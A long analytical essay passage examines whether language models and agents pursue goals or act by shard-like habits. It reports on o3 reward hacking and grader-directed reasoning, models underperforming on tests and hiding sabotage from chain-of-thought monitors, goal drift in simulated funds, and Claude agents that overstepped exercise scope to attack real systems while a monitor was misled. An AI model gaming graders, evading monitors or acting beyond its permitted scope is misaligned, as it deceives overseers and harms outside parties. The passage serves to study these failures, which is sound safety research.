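One critic argues that the essay never applied to language models and calls model-free policy gradients an irrelevant class of algorithms. The critic reasons that people plan with a model of the world and that a language model learns to imitate people in a huge number of situations, so a system like Claude has learned to behave as a model-based agent even if its later training is model-free. The critic expects such a system to optimize reward if it is smart and knowledgeable enough. A reply counters that a person who plans may still refuse to leave their family for a machine that supplies perfect experiences.

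OpenAI has since published evidence on Turner's question. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) followed o3 through part of its capability training, before any safety training. Reasoning about rewards, graders and monitors outside the task's scenario became more common in both alignment and capability tests. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, though it had not trained on alignment tasks. In one transcript, the model wrote "But we only care about grade for this conversation". In at least one test, this kind of reasoning became more common while chains of thought stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain that increase.

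Successful reward hacking remained very rare in this part of training, so reinforcement probably didn't strengthen thoughts about graders just by rewarding cheats. OpenAI suggests that reasoning about graders helps the model earn reward in many tasks, which would make it more common even when the model solves them honestly.

Pretraining changes the conclusion of the shard-style account more than its mechanism. Turner always allowed that an agent which thinks about reward while earning it will come to care more about reward, and pretraining changes how likely such thoughts are. METR's tests gave o3 only a score, not actual reward, but o3 sometimes behaved like Turner's reward optimizer and took the score without doing the task. It did this every time on one task and very rarely on most others. A tendency that makes o3 pursue the score when scoring code is in view is close to what Pope and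 Turner mean by a shard. It is much more flexible than the mouse's habit of going to the corner, since o3 invented a different trick to suit each scoring program.

### What the written reasoning reveals

Researchers could learn whether o3 wanted the score by reading its chains of thought, if these showed the real reasons for its choices. Chains of thought do reveal a good deal. METR wrote a classifier to detect reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on the private chains of thought from 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. In the flagged cases METR read, the reasoning closely matched what o3 had described in its visible output. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* describes an experiment in which models received clues to the answers of problems. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, its chain of thought almost always contained enough information for an automated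 monitor to detect that it had used the clue.

The condition in that result matters because a model can use a simple clue without writing about it. Written reasoning is also a more reliable guide to what a model did than to why it did it. OpenAI could not read the reason for o3's misaligned actions directly from its chains of thought, even where they discussed graders at length. The model used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking it, and the meanings of these words shifted during training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had a similar difficulty comparing their pairs of models. The reasoning-trained models wrote more often about features of the task that made cheating possible, but the other models may have considered the same features without writing about them.

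In a test where o3 had a strong incentive to falsify a log, misaligned actions fell from 95.2 per cent at the end of capability training to 0.7 per cent in the released model, which had also had safety training. Reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI says the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may have learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. In an impossible coding task, reasoning about oversight fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. In a test where high scores would prevent the model's release, it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

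Chains of thought may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6 Astra includes incriminating information in its chain of thought less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and has more control over what it writes there. Forkast, a news site, puts that control at 60.9 per cent for Astra and 16.1 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Forkast attributes the less legible reasoning partly to "recurrent depth", a design that repeats computation inside the network. If that is right, the model will need to write less down, and more tasks will fall outside the condition in METR's experiment.

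### How reasoning models do on the four tests

Reasoning models fail the location test more clearly than MuZero, which has a separate output for its value estimate. The program that checked answers during training is absent when people use the model. The prompt states a task, but the standard by which the model judges its attempts is spread through the same weights that produce them. A chain of thought may state the goal, but that statement is another output of the policy, and later steps may not follow it.

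These models do far better than the game players on the retargeting test, because a new prompt readily moves their competence from a geometry problem to a program. Prompts are less effective at changing what the model treats as success. On one task where o3 often cheated, METR added instructions to solve it in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. Each had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

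Such instructions had more effect in other tests, though not in all of them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit available in each setting. This brought cheating close to zero in a setting where models could log invalid sales to reach a quota, but had much less effect in the coding settings. According to the digest of Anthropic's card, an instruction against hacking reduced Claude Mythos Preview's hacking rate on impossible computer-use tasks from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent. Opus 4.6 had a higher rate with the same instruction than without it, at 31.6 per cent compared with 24.0.

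The result of the search test depends on the objective. More reasoning usually improves a model's answers, so these models pass when the objective is the task. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested how more reasoning affects cheating. If cheating were a reflex, more reasoning might lead a model to reconsider, but if it came from reasoning about the score, more reasoning should increase it. All six models they compared cheated more at high effort than at low effort, though for three the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models, however, cheated as much or more with no reasoning at all. Some of the cheating therefore seems to be habit and some planned, in proportions that vary between models and settings.

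The cleanest conflict test is in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, which uses versions of o3 from different stages of its training. The prompt gives the model an instruction and a hint that an odd number, which goes against the instruction, will earn reward. Late in capability training, o3 followed the hint more often than earlier. The same happened when the prompt called the reward a "score" or a "grade", but not when it called the reward a "cost". o3 even followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, after decoding it by reasoning alone. Telling o3 that following the hint would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning, reduced the behaviour without ending it. o3 sometimes dismissed the warning about review as a bluff. The released o3, after safety training, followed the hints less.

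o3 kept pursuing the same thing through changes of name and code, against a direct instruction, as a target-like system would. But researchers disagree about what the target is. One commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would not take such obvious bait, so o3 probably just wanted reward in the task at hand. The post's author replied that developers rarely respond to this kind of misbehaviour with heavy retraining, so such a model would risk little by taking the bait. The author thinks nobody can yet tell whether o3 sought reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

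## Language-model agents given a written goal

A reasoning model working alone stops once it has written an answer. For jobs that take hours, developers add a *scaffold*, ordinary software that supplies a goal, tools, memory and a loop, and people usually call the combination an agent. The goal is a few sentences of English that anyone can read and replace, much like the one replaceable line in Soares's broom program. The experiments below test how closely real agents match that program.

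### What is in the scaffold

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes such a loop, in which several Claude models had gone badly wrong. The tasks were security exercises. Each prompt described a fictional scenario, a target machine and a piece of secret text, the "flag", that the model had to retrieve. Without human intervention, the model then alternated between written reasoning and *tool calls* (requests for the software to run a command or fetch a page). Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one exceeded 2,000 actions.

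That is more text than a model can process at once, so the software periodically performs a *compaction*, which replaces the older text with a summary. The model may also keep its own notes in a file. On larger jobs it can start *sub-agents*, which are copies of the model that each do part of the work, but each of these incidents involved a single copy.

| Part | What it does | Where its content comes from |
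|---|---|---|
| Prompt | States the task and the rules | Developer or user |
| Reasoning and plan | Picks the next step | Model |
| Tool results | Report what an action did | The outside world |
| Summaries and notes | Carry earlier work forward | Model |
| Sub-agents' instructions | Divide up the job | Model |
| Action check | Blocks dangerous tool calls | Separate classifier |
| Ending | Stops the loop | Success, a command for giving up, or a limit on time or text |

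The action check in the table is part of the "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A classifier examines each proposed action that no rule already allows. If it refuses an action, the model receives the reason and can try something else. After three refusals in a row, the software asks the user. Anthropic leaves this check out of security exercises because it flags too many actions there.

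A person writes the goal once, at the top of the transcript, and the model writes most of what follows. After a compaction, the model works partly from its own summary of what it was doing, and that summary can change its behaviour. In the worst incident, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers in which the model said this was possible fell to nearly zero after the first compaction and jumped to about 40 per cent after the second.

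According to Anthropic's first account of the incidents, from July 2026, the exercises prescribe no particular method. None of the prompts listed which machines were in bounds. The model had to fill those gaps with whatever it had learned in training about security exercises.

### The case for goals in plain language

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) gives the strongest argument for describing scaffolded language models as aiming at goals. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town in which each resident is a language model with a written backstory, stored memories and a daily plan. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day winning over the neighbours. The stored sentences work as beliefs, desires and plans because the software feeds them to the model in those roles.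 The argument doesn't require the agent to really have mental states.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design avoids two standard failures. One is reward misspecification, in which the training signal rewards the wrong thing. Researchers once trained an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over. A language agent would get the instruction in English and have enough common sense to distinguish flipping the brick from stacking it.

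A written goal should also help prevent goal misgeneralization. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained kept collecting keys after it had enough to open every chest, but an agent that knows keys are for opening chests should stop there. Where training leaves it unclear whether an agent should seek a colour or a shape, the user can say which.

They put numbers on this by starting from an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplied four probabilities: that AI systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than ones that do, that some systems will meet situations that set off power-seeking, that this will end with humanity permanently disempowered, and that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cut the first and third tenfold and halve the second:

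$$0.4\times0.65\times0.4\times0.95\approx0.1\quad\longrightarrow\quad0.04\times0.325\times0.04\times0.95\approx0.0005$$

Milder cuts, of a half and a quarter, give 1.9 per cent. The sizes of the cuts are illustrative, so the calculation is no more reliable than the claim that written goals remove the two failures.

### Objections to the argument

One worry is that a sufficiently advanced language model running an agent might have goals of its own and plan, for example, a Valentine's Day party in a way that secretly serves them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody tells the model that its output is driving an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. Its weights also don't change while it runs, so it would have to keep any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

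The first half of this reply applies better to Smallville than to current agents. Claude reasoned at length about being in an exercise, issued its own commands and kept its own notes. The second half is still somewhat persuasive, if whoever reads the memory isn't misled by it.

When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted the paper on the Alignment Forum, a commenter asked how much of a person's real beliefs and desires text can capture, since human planners can also draw on what they have never put into words. The commenter also asked what happens if the world changes so much that the model lacks the concepts it needs.

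In the published version, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer the second question with a thought experiment. A language agent is mining the seabed, out of contact with its owners, when it comes across an unknown intelligent species that the mining harms. They concede a "real danger" that the agent would keep mining, but add that a person might too, and that the agent would probably still explain itself in readable language.

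There is also evidence that language models sometimes rationalize. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a hint in the prompt could lead a model to argue for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not much troubled by this, because they thought agents wouldn't receive biased prompts and they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. But during a long task, an agent's input fills with its earlier actions and its justifications for them, which may bias it as much as a user's hint.

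Inchul Yum accepts that language agents are easier to align but concludes that this makes them more dangerous, because malicious people will find them easier to use. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, answers that the fair comparison is with a world where AI advances without any alignment strategy. Many of the harms Yum lists, such as more surveillance, would happen in that world anyway, and the list leaves out a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Yum and Kirk-Giannini both assume that the agent faithfully pursues its written goal.

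### Whether agents keep their goal over a long run

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested that assumption with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions at the top of the input, gave a model one goal for managing the fund's shares, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owned. In each step, which covered one quarter, the model could look up data and buy or sell shares. It also received news of more successful rivals and emails from unhappy stakeholders, all favouring the opposite goal, in this case profit. None of these messages directly told it to change its goal.

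They measured drift by the share $\phi$ of the available money that went into shares that suited the goal:

$$GD=\max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}}-\phi_{\text{test}})$$

If a model invests 80 per cent of its money in line with the goal when nobody pressures it and 60 per cent when someone does, its drift is 0.2.

All four models drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. When the goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9 and the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. When the goal was low emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. A prompt that called the assigned goal the "one and only goal" and told the model to ignore the other goal removed nearly all the drift.

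A second setting resembles the keys and chests. The prompt told the model to pursue profit for a while, as a means of reaching its real goal of low emissions, and then to switch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the switch even after 64 steps of profit-seeking, which took more than 90,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). In 240 runs it never drifted in what it bought, and it only occasionally kept shares it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. So some models confused the means with the goal, even though the prompt distinguished them explicitly.

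To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length, and drift mostly fell. When they replaced only the model's own past replies with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies. Length alone therefore seems to matter less than the pattern of behaviour in the model's context, which the model tends to continue. Most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

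In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Over 30 steps of pressure towards low emissions, every model except GPT-4o mini kept to the goal of maximizing profit almost perfectly. They then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued the drift and usually made it worse. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting mostly named the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably went back to maximizing profit.

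Both experiments had the same goal in the prompt and differed only in the history. A system that chose its actions by the written goal would have sold the wrong shares at once, whoever had bought them. In a similar test with a planned switch of goals, models put new money into the right shares but kept their old shares. After the longer version, only GPT-5.1 always corrected the whole portfolio within ten steps.

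Menon and colleagues also ran, in effect, a retargeting test. After the models had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions and left the rest of the text unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3 and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the Claude version that reasons first usually switched. For some models, then, 15 steps of precedent can outweigh the stated goal.

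### How much of its ability a model applies to a goal

A model can also keep its goal and pursue it half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

$$GD=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c^*}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

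Here $R_\pi$ is the model's result, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\pi_c^*}$ is the best result a system with the same abilities could achieve. In one task the model had to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks, whose heights it could measure only roughly but as often as it liked. Suppose random choice gives 15 cm on average, full use of the model's measuring skill would give 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16.5 cm. The model's score is then 0.75.

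To estimate the middle figure, Everitt and colleagues first gave each model a single block and asked only for its height. They then simulated a builder who made measurement errors as large as the model's and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. All eight models measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built the wrong towers.

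No model got the maximum score for goal-directedness on the tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Telling a model to "really go for it" raised its score slightly. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so Everitt and colleagues suspect that goal-directedness depends more on the model than on the task.

According to the study, training may have given the models other aims, such as keeping their answers short, that conflict with careful measurement. The study tested models from early 2025 without elaborate scaffolds and had to leave out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their own actions. Claude's later behaviour in the security exercises suggests that lack of persistence is no longer the main problem.

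### Agents that wouldn't believe their surroundings were real

According to the prompts in Anthropic's exercises, the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave it access. In four incidents, Claude models left the exercise and broke into real organizations' systems. The most worrying actions were by Claude Mythos 5, which spent most of its run trying to publish harmful software in a public repository, succeeded, and then entered a real company's database. Throughout the run, it wrote that the internet around it was simulated.

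In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that this belief was part of the problem. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about 1 per cent of the time.

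KataGo misjudged its ring of stones because it had never played games with such a position. Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly, but it stopped doing so once it had a plan that depended on the incorrect interpretation.

The researchers also replayed the run from chosen points with edited evidence. Adding signs that the target was real just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility from 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of replays.

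Another experiment inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model's own turns since the reminder | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". After three turns, the reminder was still in the input word for word, but the model's own continued activity had partly overridden it. GPT-4o mini's drifting trades affected its successors in much the same way.

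The evidence for a target is also strong. Mythos 5 kept at one plan for well over a thousand actions and looked for a way round each obstacle, which a mere habit of continuing would not produce. When the researchers applied the auto-mode classifier to the transcript, the classifier refused 66 per cent of the actions. In a limited number of replays, the model often tried similar actions again after a refusal.

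Two further results suggest that some agents will give up a goal they can't reach. An unreleased research model moved onto real systems after its assigned target shut down. Anthropic replayed the run with an added instruction that let the model end a broken task without penalty. In replays that began where the target disappeared, the model quit within four turns every time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up an impossible task, but the command to quit didn't work.

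Most plausibly, the flag worked as a target and the limits on how to get it worked more like shards. Mythos 5 pursued the flag flexibly over many hours, while its respect for the boundary was strong just after something prompted it and faded within a few turns. On this view, a written goal and a written constraint can affect the model quite differently even when they are in the same prompt.

Researchers can separate the effect of the history from that of the model by having different models continue the same history. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Claude Opus 5 declined to go on every time, Mythos 5.1 in about 85 per cent of replays, and Mythos 5 itself in 23 per cent. In a simulated version that started from scratch, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs and the two newer models in about 30 per cent. The history alone therefore can't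 explain the incident. The simulation's figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because its software was designed to provoke bad behaviour and because models could correctly conclude that they were in a simulation.

The incident also bears on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's suggestion that a second model could vet an agent's plans for danger. One of Anthropic's monitors did roughly this, reading transcripts after the event. The agent's plan was in plain language, as the argument requires, but the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent.

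### When trained values and the written goal disagree

Anthropic's clearest measurement of trained restraint came from Claude Opus 4.7. During an exercise, the model came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. It recognized that the company was real, assumed the organizers had arranged for the company to take part, and attacked it. In replays from that point, the model acted against the company 69 per cent of the time. Adding a record proving that the company had existed for years made no difference.

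When the company's system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23 per cent, and nearly all the remaining cases involved only reading. The notice came from the target and the prompt still asked for the flag, so the drop must have come from the model's trained regard for permission. A direct prohibition from the operator brought the rate to zero, but because this was a new written instruction, the result is weaker evidence about the model's values.

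A defender of the aiming frame could reply that nothing was overridden here, because the prompt never meant real companies and the notice only helped the model understand the prompt. An experiment by Menon and colleagues doesn't have this ambiguity. It put models in charge of the queue in a simulated emergency room and told them to see insured patients before uninsured ones. Messages urged the models to go by medical need instead, and critical patients had a 20 per cent chance of dying at each step.

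Most of the newer models kept prioritizing insured patients for 45 steps. The exceptions were the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Menon and colleagues didn't establish whether those two models deviated because of their values. The patients were fictional, and the models may have treated them that way. Still, the models usually followed a written goal that most people would find repugnant.

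Arike and colleagues noticed that their emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, the qualities that developers train for. An email explaining how the fund could help pensioners by dropping its environmental goal had more effect on the models than a blunt demand.

### The four tests, for the loop and for the model alone

| Test | The whole loop | The model alone |
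|---|---|---|
| Location | The goal is readable, its limits often aren't | Nobody can point to an objective |
| Retargeting | Easy before a run, unreliable during one | Needs retraining |
| Search | More steps help, but also bring drift | More reasoning usually helps |
| Conflict | Often follows its own history | Often reads the same evidence correctly |

On the location test, the loop does better than any system except AlphaEvolve, whose objective is a program. A program applies its rule the same way every time, but the loop's goal is a sentence that the model has to interpret, and that interpretation is spread through the model's weights.

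Developers can retarget an agent before a run by writing a new goal, and its competence carries over to a very wide range of tasks. How the agent interprets the goal is much harder to change. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test the training hadn't covered, so retraining can change this, but it is different from retargeting the agent with a new goal.

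The loop's results on the search test are mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its assigned target before looking elsewhere, so a run that ended before then would have done no harm. The extra search served the literal goal of finding the flag but took the model away from what its developers wanted. In the trading simulation, most models drifted more after pursuing a temporary goal for 32 steps than for 16.

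The conflict test most clearly distinguishes the loop's effect from the model's. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 usually recognized real systems, but the agent built on the same weights almost never did. The loop caused this failure by feeding the model its own earlier conclusions, so a developer who tested only the model would have missed it.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, because a system with a different internal objective may behave well when doing so serves that objective. GPT-5.1 kept to its goal in every version of the trading simulation. This is good evidence that it follows written goals when choosing between portfolios of clean and dirty shares, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if the written goal conflicted with an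 objective it had learned.

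## Which shard-style claims survive a change of architecture

The shard-style account combines several claims, so asking whether the whole account is true of an agent gets a muddled answer. For example, an agent can have a goal that anyone can read and still drift with its own history. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher outside Pope and Turner's team, separated nine of the claims in December 2022.

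| Thesis | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Agents consist of shards | The running system |
| Shards mostly care about things in the agent's model of the world, not sensations or reward | The running system |
| Active shards bid for plans, in ways that past reinforcement shaped | The running system |
| The reward function poorly describes what the agent optimizes | Training |
| Value formation depends heavily on the path of training and little on architecture | Training |
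| Developers can reliably shape final values by changing the reward schedule | Training |
| Agentic shards will seize power | The long run |
| Goal misgeneralization is not a problem for alignment | What developers should do |
| The theory describes human values well | People |

The claim about people matters least here, since shard theory could describe AI systems well even if genes fix some human values in advance. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduces the theory as a perspective on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common, so it is mainly a theory of learning.

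The claim about goal misgeneralization is closer to advice. If developers understood how training forms values, flaws in the reward and in the learner could cancel out, and nobody would need to solve the two problems separately. Chan thinks separating them still helps, because researchers can first get a method to work well on average and then guard against a learner that goes wrong.

### Claims about training

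Some dependence on the path of training is uncontroversial. Chan's example is a simple learner that keeps a table of estimates of how good each action is, starts with very low estimates, and always takes the action with the highest one. The first route that earns any reward then looks best, so the learner never tries another.

Chan expects training on many tasks to remove most odd values, because a value that happened to go along with reward in one maze will reduce it in another. Turner objected that training can't select for behaviour that never happens. If AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, could get a million points from a glitch by making 300 exact moves in a row, it would practically never stumble on the sequence, so no update would strengthen it. Turner gave a 2 to 5 per cent chance that agents end up deciding mainly by something very close to reward, and about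 a 60 per cent chance that they care somewhat about reward for its own sake.

A separate search weakens Turner's objection because it tries moves in a model before the system makes them. In expert iteration, the network can learn a move from the search that it would almost never have played on its own. The search still wouldn't find the glitch unless the score rose somewhere along the 300 moves.

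A written goal doesn't change any weights by itself. But if developers train a model on thousands of tasks with different written goals, any fixed aim of its own will usually reduce its reward. The model will usually earn reward by following the written goal, or by working out what the grader checks. Chan's argument therefore supports both an obedient agent and one like o3, which followed hints about reward against its instructions.

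Chan was unsure about the claim that architecture matters little. Networks with different designs often reach similar abilities but can work very differently inside. Small transformers that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, use three to five wave-like patterns, while another type of small network uses up to 50. All of these networks get the sums right, so the difference is weak evidence about values. KataGo is a better test, because its convolutional and transformer versions both lost to cyclic attacks, but both versions used the same search. Adding a search changes what training reinforces, from moves that came before reward to moves the search selected, so the claim is plausible only for networks trained in the same way.

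Chan agrees that some sequence of situations and rewards would produce the values developers want, but expects it to be hard to find. Even the transformers that learned modular addition ended up with different patterns when only their random starting weights differed.

### Claims about the running system

Chan's main criticism is that the theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one. Without these, the claim that agents consist of contextual influences could be true of any agent. Even a perfect maximizer of one objective does different things in different rooms, and its behaviour in each room could be called a shard. Chan thinks the claim is informative only if the shards pursue different things, as a juice shard and a candy shard do.

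The theory also leaves open what form a bid takes, how much weight each shard has, and how a planner combines the bids. In an engineered search, the code specifies these details. AlphaZero's move probabilities act much like bids, though the value estimates outweigh them as the search grows. In best-of-n sampling, the language model's habits determine which answers are generated but don't affect which one is selected.

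A written goal enters a language model as more text, alongside tool results and the model's own earlier steps, and the trained weights determine how much influence each has. The shard-style picture of competing bids therefore fits an agent with a written goal better than it fits AlphaZero.

A claim about how a network was trained can be true while a similar claim about the whole system is false. Best-of-n sampling shows why, with $\theta$ for the network's weights and $S$ for the score:

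$$a=\arg\max_{a_i\in\{a_1,\dots,a_n\}}S(a_i),\qquad a_i\sim\pi_\theta$$

The training claims concern how $\theta$ got its values, so they still hold if an engineer changes $S$ or $n$ and leaves $\theta$ alone. Similarly, the small Leela network keeps its learned preference for quiet moves when it runs inside a search, but the network and search together usually play the winning sacrifice.

### Whether one shard takes over

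By an agentic shard, Chan means one that pursues its goal strategically in every context, whereas a reflex-like shard waits for its cue. For example, someone who wants to be healthy may avoid the street with the candy store. Their candy habit then never gets its cue, so nothing reinforces it, while the wish to be healthy keeps getting stronger. In Chan's toy model, each shard $i$ has a strength $x_i$, and the agent follows it with probability

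$$\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Suppose two shards start with equal strength, and each success adds 1 to the agentic shard's strength and nothing to the reflex shard's. The agent follows the reflex half the time at first, 5 per cent of the time after three successes, and less than 1 per cent after five.

This argument requires reinforcement to continue while the agent chooses its own situations. AlphaZero meets that condition in self-play, but it has only one scoring function from the start, so it has no competing goals. A deployed language model's weights usually don't change, so one goal could become dominant only through something that persists, such as the transcript, a notes file that later runs read, or further training on what the model wrote.

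The online discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* considers whether the theory still holds now that people can read some of a model's reasoning. One participant thinks the theory describes current language models fairly well, and animals better than adult humans. But they expect more intelligent and reflective systems to become maximizers, or to treat reward as their target, by default, because a smarter network would probably represent reward itself and not only things that correlate with it.

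Another participant argued that a more agentic shard would eventually take control, then noticed that Chan lists this among the theory's claims and wondered whether the theory describes only an intermediate stage. Both participants expect systems to end up with something like a single goal, and they differ mainly over whether this counts against the theory. A theory that allows both a bundle of motives and a single goal predicts little unless it specifies when one replaces the other.

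Turner came closest to this in an exchange with Wei Dai, who asked whether a shard-based agent would eventually maximize one utility function, which gives every outcome a single score. Turner thought many would, and imagined an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds, but whose dog shard keeps interrupting its work with daydreams about dogs. It ends up with fewer of both than it could have had. Given time and the ability to modify itself, the agent would adopt a way of deciding that avoids this waste.

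Turner thought an agent's original shards would still determine whether it accepted a proposed utility function. If the agent foresaw that maximizing the function would fill half the universe with dog-like squiggles and half with diamond-like ones, its shards would lead it to reject the function. Turner also expected agents to become coherent mainly in situations they expect to face, since working out a policy for very strange ones wastes effort.

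Dai replied that the shards might pick a bad function by mistake, that a function could suit the AI's shards but not people, and that competition could push AIs to become optimizers before they were ready. The first worry has some experimental support, since Turner's safeguard relies on foresight and the robot planners often overrated plans unlike the ones they had learned from.

Critics have also complained that shard theorists skip the most interesting question, how something like a rational agent could emerge from a collection of shards. Turner agreed that the gap between simple reflexes and shards that negotiate is substantial, but thought it smaller than critics suggested. Turner also admitted to having burned out before getting past the introductory material and to having turned to experiments instead.

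### Whether models are becoming more coherent

Researchers can test whether models are moving towards one consistent set of preferences by giving them many choices between pairs of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues did this with language models in 2025 and reported that larger models had more coherent preferences, which fitted a single utility function.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that the real test is whether such preferences carry over to new cases. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They turned 100 of the outcomes into ladders of seven versions, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes, running each comparison 20 times. A ladder passed against an outcome only if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

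| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning improved every model, but the largest model was less coherent than Mini with or without it. The test is strict, because one small dip fails a whole ladder, so Ajayi and colleagues also measured the overall trends. But a model that always chose the first option would pass, because it would produce a 50% win rate at every step. Another model, GPT-5.5, checked the order of each ladder, so a model with consistent but unusual tastes could look incoherent.

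*Hot Mess* found that longer reasoning made mistakes less consistent, but it measured errors on tasks, so this result doesn't contradict it. The result supports the discussion participant's expectation that reflection would make models more coherent, but only for choices made within a single answer.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) holds that coherence grows with scale and that developers increasingly train models to be consistent. It cites work on OLMo-2-32B, an open model that by the end of pretraining already had an internal signal of how good or bad things were. The model's choices hardly depended on that signal until a later stage of training, when developers taught it to favour some answers over others. This fits the training claims well, because training connected an existing concept to decisions. The paper also cites evidence that training for self-consistency can reinforce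 harmful traits as well as good ones. So a model could become coherent because developers trained it to, without one shard defeating the others.

A scaffold can also be less coherent than its parts. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), one component of an agent gave one baseball league a 0.53 chance of winning the 2026 World Series, and another component gave the other league a 0.51 chance, for an unrounded total of 1.034. Someone who sold the agent a bet on each league at those prices, each paying $1 if that league won, would collect about $1.03 and pay out $1 whichever league won. The error is small, but improving either component by itself wouldn't necessarily remove it.

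### Whether model-free training is the right dividing line

Turner's essay addressed model-free training, but a recent theorem makes the line between model-free and model-based systems much less useful for deciding whether to apply the shard-style account or the aiming frame. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered an agent that is given goals such as "reach this place, then that one". They proved that if the agent does nearly as well as possible on a wide enough range of long goals, anyone can reconstruct the rules of its world by giving it goals and watching what it does. The result holds for any training method.

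Their proof assumed that the agent always acts the same way in the same circumstances and sees everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions. It still requires a world with finitely many states, fixed rules, and a way to get from any state to any other.

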